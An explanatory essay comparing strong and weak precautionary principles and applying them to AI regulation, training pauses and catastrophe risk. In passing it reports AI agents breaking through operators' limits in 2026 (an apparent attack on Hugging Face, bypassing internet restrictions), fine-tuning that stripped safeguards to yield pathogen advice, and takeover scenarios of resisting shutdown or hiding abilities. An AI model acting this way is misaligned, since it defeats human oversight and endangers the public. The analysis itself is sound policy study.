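# Strong and weak precautionary principles and what they imply for artificial intelligence

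## What precautionary principles say

A precautionary principle is a guide to acting on a possible serious harm before scientists have settled whether the harm is real. It took shape in West Germany in the 1970s, when officials facing acid rain, damaged forests and a polluted North Sea adopted the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the principle of taking care in advance. Diplomats then wrote the idea into international agreements, including a 1987 declaration on the North Sea. Scholars have since counted more than twenty definitions of "the precautionary principle", some of which would lead a government to quite different decisions about artificial intelligence.

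Suppose a company asks a government for permission to train an AI system more capable than any before it. Some researchers warn that the system could help people build weapons, or that its operators could lose control of it. Other equally qualified researchers think these fears are groundless. The government has to decide, and it can be wrong in two ways. If it refuses and the system would have been harmless, it has acted on a false alarm, and people lose any benefits the system would have brought. If it agrees and the system turns out to be harmful, it has missed a danger.

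Statisticians call these mistakes type I and type II errors. They start from a null hypothesis, the default assumption that two things are unconnected (here, training the system and the harm people fear from it). A type I error is a false alarm, which rejects that assumption when it is true, and a type II error is a missed danger, which keeps it when it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses antivirus software as an example. A scanner that reacts to the slightest suspicion will block harmless programs, and one that waits for strong signs will let some malicious ones through. A better scanner could make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but adjusting the sensitivity of an existing one reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

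Scientists usually try harder to avoid false alarms than missed dangers, because a false claim, once accepted, distorts the work that others build on it. Regulators who do the same may cause great harm. Officials disregarded the risk of lung disease from asbestos while the causal link was unproven, and by the time researchers had established it, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. Several philosophers therefore understand precaution as a preference for false alarms over missed dangers in regulation, though not in science. This is a reasonable first approximation, but it does not specify how many false alarms a society should accept to avoid one missed danger, and much of the disagreement over precaution is about that number.

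### Manson's three parts

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that all versions of the principle share one structure. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) divides that structure into three parts: a damage condition, which specifies the kind of harm that matters; a knowledge condition, which specifies how much people must know about the link between an activity and the harm; and a remedy. If the activity meets the damage condition, and the evidence for the link meets the knowledge condition, decision makers should apply the remedy.

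The government in the example could fill in these blanks in many ways. Its damage condition might be the death of millions, or only a rise in online fraud. Even this condition is less simple than it looks, because people misjudge what is harmful. Turner and Hartzell point out that for many years almost everyone thought forest fires were bad for the environment, and ecologists now think otherwise.

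The knowledge condition causes more problems. The weakest version requires only that nobody can rule the harm out. Manson called the principle that combines this condition with catastrophic harm the "catastrophe principle". He rejected it because nobody can rule out that the precaution itself will lead to catastrophe. A stricter condition would require some evidence. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes an intermediate case for AI, in which policymakers tighten safety standards based on interim results from red-teaming (tests in which people try to get a system to behave dangerously), without waiting for the final results or a study that establishes the precise probability of harm.

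Raising the evidence requirement much further leads to what Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. The more evidence a principle requires before it applies, the less useful it is in the unsettled cases people wanted it for.

Remedies vary as widely. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds, each with a counterpart in the AI case. The government could forbid the training (abstinence), allow it under safeguards that make an accident less likely (prevention), limit who may use the finished system so that an accident does less damage (mitigation), or make the company set money aside beforehand to repair whatever goes wrong (amelioration). All of these count as precautions, so people can agree that precautions are needed and still disagree about which to take.

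Turner and Hartzell conclude that no wording of the principle becomes precise without becoming implausible, which may be too pessimistic. Randall's 2011 account, as summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, turns the three parts into adjustable quantities: given evidence stronger than *E* that an activity raises a threat more serious than *T*, decision makers should use a remedy more potent than *R*. A government can then accept weaker evidence where the threat is graver, or where the remedy will produce new evidence. Somebody still has to choose the values of *E*, *T* and *R*.

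### Rio, Wingspread and Blackwelder

Three short texts show the range of precautionary principles. The mildest is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states that face a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. States are to apply it according to their capabilities. It covers only the environment, so anyone who applies it to AI is arguing by analogy.

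Principle 15 does little more than rule out scientific uncertainty as a reason for not taking precautions. Turner and Hartzell observe that a company that takes no precautions fully complies with it, so long as the company never gives scientific uncertainty as its reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this feature more charitably, as a rule about which arguments are admissible. The government in the example may still permit the training because the safeguards would cost too much or because the feared harm is slight, but not merely because the researchers disagree.

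The second text, the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*, came out of a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Racine, Wisconsin, where some 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met to define the principle. It calls for precautions when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The signatories also wanted an open and democratic process and an examination of all the alternatives, including no action. They meant precaution to extend to "all human endeavors", which makes the statement easier to apply to AI than the Rio Declaration. The statement does not mention cost or who should pay for the precautions.

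Brent Blackwelder, then president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, presented the most demanding version to a U.S. Senate subcommittee in *Cloning* (Blackwelder 2002). He wanted a ban on cloning to produce children and at least a moratorium on cloning embryos for research. Under his version, if an activity risks significant damage to health or the environment, and scientists are uncertain about the nature or likelihood of that damage, society should prevent the activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

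| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 | Blackwelder, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm | Serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm | Significant damage |
| Remedy | Cost-effective measures | Precautions of no stated kind | Stopping the activity |
| Mention of cost | Yes, as a limit on the measures | None | None |
| Burden of proof | No mention | On the proponent | On the proponent, by implication |
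| Standard of proof | No mention | No mention | Evidence that the damage will not occur |

Blackwelder's version is the harshest because of its remedy and its last row, but the texts do not grow stricter in every row. Wingspread has the lowest threshold of harm, and Blackwelder's threshold is closer to Rio's.

The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, and so who loses if it is inconclusive, while the standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be. If the government bears the burden, an AI training run can go ahead until officials show that it is dangerous; if the company bears it, the run must wait until the company shows that it is safe. Neither arrangement determines how safe the run must be. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proponent who bears the burden has to prove safety only up to some threshold, which may be well short of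 certainty. The encyclopedia therefore rejects the common objection that reversing the burden would halt all progress because nobody can prove absolute safety.

The objection is fair against Blackwelder's wording, though. Taken literally, that wording requires certainty that a new technology will do no damage. This would be stricter than the standard for conviction in American criminal trials, "beyond reasonable doubt", which one estimate puts at a probability above 99 per cent but below 100.

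The burden of proof also affects what people find out. Arcuri, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that a firm has a motive to study its product if it must show the product is safe, but may prefer not to look if the product is presumed safe until someone proves otherwise. She would split the burden. Those who want a restriction would offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the activity's proponents would supply information about it before getting approval. This seems sensible for the training decision, because the company knows most about its own system and outsiders can hardly prove a danger they cannot test for.

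Authors use "strong" and "weak" in different ways. Some call a version weak if it merely permits precautions and strong if it requires them. Others count the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature as strong. Under the Charter, activities should not proceed while their potential adverse effects are not fully understood, which is closer to Blackwelder than to Wingspread. The European Environment Agency lists "different and confusing definitions" among the obstacles to a common understanding. From here on, this report bases its definitions on the three texts. Under a weak precautionary principle, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Under a strong one, a threat of harm calls for precautions even if nobody has established cause and effect, and the proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof. A super-strong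 one bars the activity until evidence shows that the harm will not occur.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Lack of full scientific certainty" can describe very different states of knowledge. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put probabilities on the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot.

A bank that screens loan applications with an AI model faces risk in this sense. It can count how often the model wrongly refused good customers last year and, if next year's applicants are much like last year's, expect about the same rate. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the outcomes but have no probabilities for them. For example, testers may ask whether a new system would enable an amateur to make a dangerous pathogen. The answer is yes or no, but if the public has never had access to a comparable system, there is no record from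 which to calculate a frequency. Bounded uncertainty lies between risk and Knightian uncertainty. People know only that a probability falls within some range.

Ignorance is a deeper problem than unknown odds, because some possible outcomes have not been identified. Blackwelder told the senators that a U.S. Department of Agriculture programme had brought in a disease that swiftly wiped out America's great chestnut trees. If the people who approved the imports had never considered blight, they could not have weighed its likelihood.

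These distinctions matter because decision theorists have different rules for different states of knowledge. One can weigh each outcome by its likelihood if probabilities are available. Some theorists use maximin when there are none, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Precaution can also apply outside Knightian uncertainty. The Rio wording covers cases where scientists agree on a very rough probability, because they still lack full certainty.

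### The hazards that compete

A regulator of AI faces several kinds of hazard, and money and attention spent on one are not available for another. The most severe are catastrophic scenarios, in which AI causes or enables events that could kill a large part of humanity or permanently end human control. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study in international law, states that the scientific debate over the existential threat from AI is unsettled, and that the threat could therefore, in theory, require precautionary regulation. It also states that opponents of regulation rely on this lack of certainty to ignore calls for urgent action. Principle 15 excludes that argument, at least where the proposed measures are cost-effective.

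Fraud, discrimination and faulty automated decisions are smaller AI harms that already happen often. The evidence for them is better because there are victims to count. They will tend to rank second under a principle based mainly on how bad the worst outcome could be, but may rank first under one that gives weight to the evidence.

The remaining harms come from restriction itself. They are chiefly forgone benefits, the gains people lose when a technology is restricted or delayed. The biologist Rudolf Jaenisch raised this concern at Blackwelder's hearing. He too opposed cloning to produce children, but he wanted research on cloned embryos to proceed under tight regulation. According to *Senate Hearing 107-541*, he asked the U.S. senators whether they wanted to tell patients with debilitating diseases to wait an unspecified number of years for a treatment. The same complaint recurs with AI.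 *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* describes a prominent criticism that precaution unduly limits the gains from new technology, and some industry groups have proposed an innovation principle, which would have regulators consider each rule's effect on innovation.

That work also contains the reply that a failure in an AI system connected to critical infrastructure could spread quickly into other safety-critical systems. Where such cascades are likely, comparing costs and benefits can itself favour precaution. Before deciding which hazard to put first, a regulator therefore also needs evidence of how closely AI systems are tied to one another and to the services people depend on.

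## The case that strong precaution puts AI catastrophe first

People who would apply a strong precautionary principle to the training decision usually have catastrophic scenarios in mind, and they reason roughly as follows:

1. A catastrophic AI scenario would harm people everywhere, and nobody could reverse it.
2. Nobody could therefore learn from the mistake and do better next time.
3. New kinds of AI system have a short record, so the absence of disaster so far is weak evidence that they are safe.
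4. Those who build such systems should therefore have to show that they are safe before going ahead.

The second premise is central to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Climate change is slow enough to allow governments some trial and error. If people lose control of a system that can outwit its operators, they may not get a second chance, because it could resist attempts to switch it off, copy itself across the internet, or hide its abilities until it was too late. The paper adds that humanity has been lucky with nuclear weapons, because they are hard to build and other states can monitor their manufacture. Software is much easier to copy and conceal.

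The conclusion does not yet follow, because a government could accept the first three premises and still permit the training if it thought the chance of disaster was tiny. Defenders need a reason why even a tiny chance should be enough to forbid the training, and one such reason comes from the mathematics of gambling and insurance.

### Small risks that add up

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their case on ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who loses part of his money can still win it back, but if he loses all of it he has nothing left to bet, just as a species cannot recover from extinction.

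Suppose each new generation of AI systems carried a 1 per cent chance of ruin. Humanity's chance of surviving two generations would be 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent, and its chance of surviving 100 would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In general, if the chance of ruin is *p* each time and people take the risk *n* times, the chance of survival is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Taleb and colleagues use a smaller risk of one in ten thousand, but this only delays the result, since the chance of survival still falls to 37 per cent after about 10,000 repetitions. They conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

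This conclusion may not follow, because the formula assumes that *p* stays the same and that people keep taking the risk. If the first generation carried a 1 per cent risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never exceed 2 per cent, however many generations followed. The total risk therefore depends largely on whether developers get better at safety faster than their systems get more dangerous. But part of the argument still holds. Each risk looks acceptable on its own, and the government's reason for accepting the first is an equally good reason for accepting the next. A government that approves a training run with a 1 per cent chance of ruin should therefore ask how many such runs it is prepared to approve.

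Taleb and colleagues have a second argument, which does not depend on repetition. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so the harm is infinite, and an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. No finite benefit could outweigh it. This measure is too strong to guide anyone, because it makes a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction exactly as bad as an even chance. A benefit that lasted forever would also be infinite by the same measure, although they assume that gains are finite.

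The third premise, that a clean record is weak evidence of safety, is better supported. In the decades before 2008, economic data looked so stable that economists spoke of a "great moderation", while banks were becoming more dependent on one another and a general collapse was becoming more likely. A process with a 1 per cent chance of disaster per trial has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 300 trials without one, so by the usual statistical standard it takes about 300 uneventful trials to rule out a risk of 1 per cent. Nobody has trained 300 generations of advanced AI models, and each generation differs from the last, so the record of earlier models is weaker evidence about the next one than repeated trials of the same model would be.

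The same reasoning works against people who dismiss AI risk because forecasts about AI are unreliable. Unreliable forecasts mean the outcome could be much better or much worse than expected, and the worse possibility matters more where ruin is possible. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, a statement on Read's website, makes this point about climate sceptics, who tend to mention only the chance that warming will be milder than scientists think.

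### Why the principle stops at systemic harm

If this reasoning applied to every risk of serious harm, it would forbid crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by limiting their principle to systemic harm, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system. Crossing the road doesn't qualify, because one pedestrian's fatal mistake does not kill other pedestrians and, if anything, makes them more careful.

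They apply the precautionary principle only where exposure is systemic rather than local and the harm has "fat tails" rather than "thin tails". In all other cases, they recommend ordinary risk management, including comparisons of costs and benefits. Fat tails mean that a single extreme event can make up a large share of the total, and thin tails mean that it can't. Body weight has thin tails, since no person weighs as much as ten average adults. Heart attacks do too, because no single day could account for 99 per cent of a year's total. Wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion, and so do pandemics and financial crises.

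The paper's main examples show where this line falls. An accident at a nuclear power station can be terrible, but it is mostly local and engineers have studied it thoroughly, so governments can weigh up a modest amount of nuclear power in the usual way. Genetically modified crops can breed with wild plants, and nobody can then separate the two or recall the modification. The paper therefore applies the principle to these crops but not to vaccination.

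Limiting the principle to threats of ruin also leaves room for experiment. On this view, progress has come from tinkering in which mistakes stay small and people learn from them. Treating a local harm as ruinous can do more damage than the harm itself, like dangerous surgery to remove a benign growth. Even when the threat of ruin is real, Taleb and colleagues would rather remove the dangerous activity or put up barriers than add a new intervention, which may bring systemic risks of its own. Halting AI training would fit this preference better than building a powerful AI system to guard against others.

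*The Precautionary Principle*, by Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues, does not discuss AI, although its project page describes the argument as not limited to genetically modified organisms. Applied to AI, the argument would separate local harms from harms that spread, which regulators often discuss together. A bank whose model wrongly refuses good customers causes a local harm, which the bank can find and correct. If thousands of banks, hospitals and power companies relied on one model, a hidden flaw could affect them all, just as one blight can destroy the whole crop in a country that grows a single variety of potato. According to Taleb and colleagues, scientists can establish whether harm would spread through a system without knowing what form it will take. A regulator could therefore ask in advance whether anyone could switch off a widely used model without also switching off the services that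 depend on it.

People who accept the framework can still disagree about how it applies to particular cases. The Philippine Supreme Court relied on the precautionary principle in a decision against genetically modified crops, and defenders of the decision cited this work. Scientists in the Philippines and the United States called the decision anti-science. AI could easily lead to the same dispute, with some people seeing a systemic danger and others a collection of local ones.

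### Regulating the technology or its uses

At a U.S. congressional hearing, an IBM representative argued that lawmakers should regulate only the applications of AI, such as making credit decisions or screening job applicants. The law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), call this approach myopic. They want governments to regulate AI as a technology, from a system's design through its training and testing to its release.

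Arbel and colleagues base part of their case on the difficulty of controlling a model after its release. Meta spent an estimated $5 million training a language model with built-in safeguards, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology removed them for about $200. The altered model then gave advice on obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, but the experiment shows how little a developer's intentions may count once other people have the model. A law about uses would have to reach everyone who holds a copy, while a law about development has to reach only the few companies that can afford to train such models.

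Arbel and colleagues also argue that some dangers come from what the systems are, whatever people use them for. A highly capable system that acts on its own is hard to predict in any application. Separate laws for each harm would be slow to write and would leave gaps, especially for harms nobody has foreseen, and lawsuits come only after the damage. In one training run at OpenAI, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce what people disapproved of most. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. The output was merely offensive, but Arbel and colleagues want regulators to treat such an event as a major accident, because the same error in a more dangerous system might be impossible to repair.

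They therefore propose that a firm should need a licence before developing a new system or using an existing one in a new setting. The firm would have to justify its plans on grounds such as safety, accuracy and non-discrimination. This is a strong precautionary principle because the firm has to make the case. It is not a super-strong one, because they do not want to ban AI research and a licensing authority could approve valuable uses with low risks.

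They think a large-scale calamity is unlikely and human extinction even less likely, but they still favour precaution, partly because of the maximin rule. They add that a society that goes slowly can speed up later, whereas extinction is irreversible. Critics of delay respond that the deaths of people waiting for a treatment are irreversible too. They also don't want regulators to neglect frequent AI harms. They reject the idea that concern about one kind of harm must come at the expense of the other, and expect a licensing system set up for today's discrimination and fraud to help with future catastrophes. This is plausible for laws, which can cover both, but less so for inspectors, whose time is limited.

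### A duty under international law

National licences would do little about a system trained in another country. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI because of the danger of extinction. The argument combines precaution with the human right to life.

Precaution began in environmental law, but states have since written it into agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. The paper infers that it is now a general principle of international law, broad enough to cover AI. It argues that the principle can require action as well as permit it. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to due diligence, the duty to take reasonable care, and held that this duty applies where scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

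The right to life is a second source of the same duty. It requires states to protect people from threats to their lives, including natural ones, as well as to refrain from killing them arbitrarily. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect to a natural disaster. The threat need not be immediate, and the United Nations Human Rights Committee has considered the danger to life from a rise in sea level 10 to 15 years ahead. The duty to protect matters for AI because human rights treaties bind states, not companies. A private AI developer does not violate the right to life under these treaties, but a state may do so by failing to regulate that developer. People can also take complaints to existing human rights courts and committees.

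Each step is open to dispute. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel concluded that lawyers had not settled whether precaution was a general principle of international law, and some scholars still apply it only to the environment. In cases about policing, the European Court of Human Rights has required a "real and immediate" risk to life, a standard that the risk of a future AI catastrophe would hardly meet. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution, but in discussing environmental harm. The argument is best understood as a reasonable proposal for extending the law, not as a description of what courts already require.

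Even if the obligation were accepted, it would fall short of a strong precautionary principle. States would have to regulate AI, but they would not have to make developers prove its safety. The paper acknowledges that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read such a reversal into a treaty on the River Uruguay. The paper still argues that states should require developers to prove safety, because developers hold most of the relevant information and can deal with some risks only at the design stage.

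### What developers would have to show

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all intellectual tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The first condition brings the statement close to a super-strong principle, though it requires scientific consensus rather than certainty. The second condition is separate from evidence of safety, so public opposition could keep the prohibition in place even if scientists agreed that development was safe.

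A safety case is a less sweeping way to meet the burden of proof. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular purpose and setting. Engineers write them for hazardous installations, and in September 2026 OpenAI published a post on safety cases as a step before its frontier training continues. The developer has to state its assumptions in a safety case, so others can challenge them. How much protection this gives depends on who decides whether the case is good enough. If the developer decides, the company that bears the burden of proof also judges whether it has met it.

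The same problem arises with the pauses of 2026. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that in July a swarm of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

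In September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company was stopping all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This resembles a strong precautionary principle because work stops until the developer has grounds to think it safe. But OpenAI itself decides when it is confident enough to resume, and it stopped only after something had gone wrong.

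A company can also drop a burden it took on voluntarily. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed the promise from its safety policy, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, and if they continue, the world may be no safer. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The paper proposes law that binds everyone as the remedy.

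Law would not solve the problem of alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue their goals while respecting human values, which Arbel and colleagues call "a major, unresolved concern". If nobody knows how to show that a very capable system is safe, a rule that requires developers to show it will stop the system from being built until someone learns how. A strong principle would then have the same effect as a super-strong one. Some defenders of the strong principle would welcome this, but those who want licences rather than bans need to specify what evidence, short of solving alignment, would be enough.

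### Which threats are credible

Anyone can make up a catastrophe. Suppose someone claims that a new spreadsheet program will cause human extinction by a route nobody has yet discovered. No experiment can rule this out, so if any possibility of ruin outweighs every benefit, the government would have to ban the program.

The usual reply is that the principle applies only to credible threats. Taleb and colleagues consider a similar objection about the Loch Ness monster, whose non-existence nobody has proved. They answer that the monster, if real, would endanger only people in the loch. That answer does not cover the spreadsheet, whose imagined harm is global. They give a better answer to the claim that scratching one's nose might, through a long chain of effects, end life on Earth. The Earth has survived trillions of comparable small disturbances, so the danger is practically zero. A long record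 of similar events can therefore rebut a claim of ruin, and spreadsheets have a fairly long record.

*What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* asks for a "sane possibility" of catastrophe but doesn't explain how to identify one. Courts have given more guidance. Besides the law of the sea tribunal's "plausible indications", *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice that authorities must act once they know of serious scientific information alleging a potential risk to health. It also cites a World Trade Organization decision on asbestos, which allowed governments to rely in good faith on a minority scientific view if it was "qualified and respected". These tests require that someone competent has given reasons, but not a majority of experts or a numerical probability.

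Catastrophic AI scenarios pass such tests, but not by a wide margin. The proposed mechanism is that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve the goal. Some prominent researchers take the danger seriously, though equally prominent ones do not. In 2024 Arbel and colleagues found fairly strong evidence that AI systems deceive people but little evidence that they seek power, and described the case for concern as "theoretical and suggestive". The incidents of 2026 have added to that case, because AI agents broke through limits their operators had set, but they were a long way from irreversible harm to the whole world.

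The spreadsheet fails because it has no mechanism and no competent witnesses, so the reply works. But once credibility matters, it seems odd that it should matter only at the threshold, so that a danger with barely enough evidence gets the same absolute priority as one with a great deal. A government that wants to respond more firmly to the better-supported danger has to ask how likely each one is, and cannot treat every genuine risk of ruin as inevitable.

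## The objection that precaution also condemns regulation and delay

Refusing to allow a training run is risky too. The refusal could delay a cancer treatment, or leave the lead in AI to a country that takes fewer precautions, and nobody can prove that it won't. A strong precautionary principle calls for precautions against a threat of serious harm even if the threat is unproven, so it seems to count against the refusal as well as the training.

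Neil Manson raised this problem in 2002 when he rejected the catastrophe principle, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein built much of his book *Laws of Fear* (2005) around it. In the same year the philosopher Steve Clarke applied it to proposals to halt research in AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering for fear of catastrophe. For the training decision, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody may take an action that threatens serious harm until its proponents have shown that it is safe, even if the link between the action and the harm is uncertain.
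2. Permitting the training threatens serious harm, and nobody can show that it is safe.
3. The government therefore may not permit the training.
4. Forbidding the training also threatens serious harm, and nobody can show that this is safe either.
5. The government therefore may not forbid the training.
6. The government must either permit the training or forbid it.

Sunstein called the strong precautionary principle paralysing because a government breaks it by acting, by doing nothing and by any compromise between the two.

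A defender could reject line 4 by saying that the principle applies to new technologies, not to laws. The answer would then depend on which option is new. If hospitals had relied on an AI system for years and a government proposed to switch it off, switching it off would be the new option. The Wingspread signatories can hardly use this defence anyway, since they meant precaution to cover all human endeavours, including lawmaking.

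Line 1 is more open to doubt. It fits Blackwelder's super-strong version, whose standard of proof no ban could meet either. But the strong principle calls only for precautions, and some precautions pose little threat to anyone. If the government permits the training on condition that the company reports its test results, that condition seems unlikely to do serious harm. The contradiction is therefore a problem mainly for bans and long delays.

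Clarke concluded that versions of the precautionary principle strong enough to support significant restrictions on future technologies give contradictory advice, while versions weak enough to avoid the contradiction do not support the restrictions. The charge of contradiction depends on the factual claim that restrictions themselves threaten serious harm.

### Why people overlook the costs of restriction

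People who invoke the precautionary principle don't usually feel paralysed. Sunstein argues that this is because they look at only some of the risks, which he attributes to several habits of mind. People judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example. When a bad outcome is vivid enough, they pay little attention to how unlikely it is. They mind losing something they have more than failing to gain something of equal value. They tend to trust what is natural and suspect what is man-made, and they often overlook an intervention's effects on everything connected to it.

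All of these could distort a decision about AI. Films often show machines turning on their makers, but never a patient who dies in 2040 because a law delayed a drug until 2045. The patient's death would look natural, so nobody would blame the law. A ban on training seems to remove a danger if one forgets that the developers may move abroad.

But the same habits can also lead people to overlook the risks of AI, because no one can remember a human extinction and companies spend a great deal of money on making the benefits of AI vivid. Sunstein's account explains how people could miss the harm a restriction does, but it does not show how large that harm is.

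### What a restriction could cost

Nick Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI sped up medical research enough to prevent 1 per cent of these deaths, a rule that delayed this by a year would result in about 620,000 more deaths. The 1 per cent is only a guess, however, and a rule for the most capable systems need not stop researchers from using narrower ones to look for drugs. Bostrom himself doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because many new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach patients around the world.

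A restriction could also deprive people of defences. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help attackers break in or help owners repair the flaws first. If a government halts new models while criminals keep the old ones, defenders may wait longer for tools that would protect them. Bostrom makes the same point about pandemics and other dangers unrelated to AI, which a more advanced system might help counter. How much this matters depends on whether new models help defenders more than attackers, which could vary by model.

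Probably the most common argument against a national pause is that if one country stops and another continues, the most capable systems may end up with developers who take fewer precautions. This argument does not always hold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a state's best response to a rival's policy, which depends on the gap in capability between them and the likelihood of a catastrophe. Above a certain threshold of risk, a state does best to pause whatever its rival does, because winning a race to build something nobody can control is no better than losing it. The paper uses a risk of 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers. However, a survey average is weak evidence of the actual risk, and leaders who think the danger is small will keep racing even if the true figure is above the threshold.

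Restriction can concentrate power as well. A licence costs large and small firms about the same, so licensing favours large firms and may leave a few of them in control of AI. If the law exempts national security, as governments usually insist, development could move from companies to the military, with less openness and less democratic control. Enforcing a worldwide ban would require extensive inspection, which Bostrom worries could push the world towards totalitarianism.

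Treatments delayed by a restriction are forgone benefits, however large. But a restriction could also help a reckless rival or give one state a monopoly on powerful AI, and either could contribute to an AI catastrophe. The restriction may therefore carry a small risk of the same kind of disaster it was meant to prevent, which is also a problem for maximin.

### Permission by default

Several American think tanks have concluded from these drawbacks that governments should generally permit AI and deal with problems as they appear. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Castro and McLaughlin (2019) recommend the innovation principle instead of precaution. They think most innovations are beneficial and pose modest, reversible risks that markets, courts and existing laws can usually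 manage. They still support regulation where those are not enough and the potential harm is more than minor.

They divide precautionary policies into those that treat AI as too dangerous to allow at all, too dangerous without proof of safety, and too dangerous without strict rules. A few of their examples do look excessive. In 2017 a group representing the taxi industry urged New York to ban self-driving cars for 50 years, mainly to protect jobs. San Francisco introduced delivery-robot permits that cost over $1,400 for one robot and lasted 180 days, with one possible extension. These cases are good evidence that people use precaution to protect incumbents. But they have little to do with catastrophe, so they don't help much in deciding whether a government should allow the training of a system that its makers may be unable to control.

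When they discuss catastrophe, Castro and McLaughlin rely mostly on experts who dismissed the risk. One of them, the head of a robotics company, compared the chance of a scientist building a murderous AI to the chance of someone accidentally building the space station out of Lego. Such dismissals were easier to defend in 2019, before the incidents that led to the pauses of 2026.

Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, focuses more on what precaution stops people from learning. Engineers improve a product by letting people use it, finding out how it fails and correcting it. A rule that forbids the experiment prevents the failure, but it also prevents engineers from learning from it. The rule may also miss the harms that matter, because nobody anticipates many of them before a system is in use. Thierer therefore wants experiments to be legal by default, with lawsuits, product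 recalls and consumer protection law to deal with the damage. This argument is convincing for a faulty loan model, which a bank can correct. But it depends on someone surviving the mistake, and defenders of strong precaution deny that anyone would survive a catastrophe.

*Rules for Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, mainly argues that regulation should be based on evidence. It says that before regulating, officials should show that a problem exists, define the result they want, and list and rank the possible solutions. A few isolated examples are not enough, because the problem should be substantial and typically systemic. CEI adds that regulations often cause market failures by keeping out competitors who would have met people's needs. This in effect moves the burden of proof back to the government. The standard is workable for frequent AI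 harms because they leave a record, but no such record exists for a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

The American Enterprise Institute objects to the way governments have put precaution into law. The European Union's AI Act sorts applications by the risk officials expect from them, and imposes testing and monitoring on the riskiest. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that this approach was developed for older AI that analyses large data sets, and does not suit language models such as ChatGPT, which are a different computing paradigm. AEI also warns that precaution can distort a regulator's priorities and serve as an excuse for protectionism. It prefers rules for particular applications to general ones, but this proposal faces the difficulties that Arbel and colleagues raised about regulating only uses.

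The United States government has taken a similar line. On 26 September 2026 President Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026), and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Trump refused to slow development, but he did not rule out every precaution. On the day of his vow, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary, so no company has to prove anything before it trains a new system.

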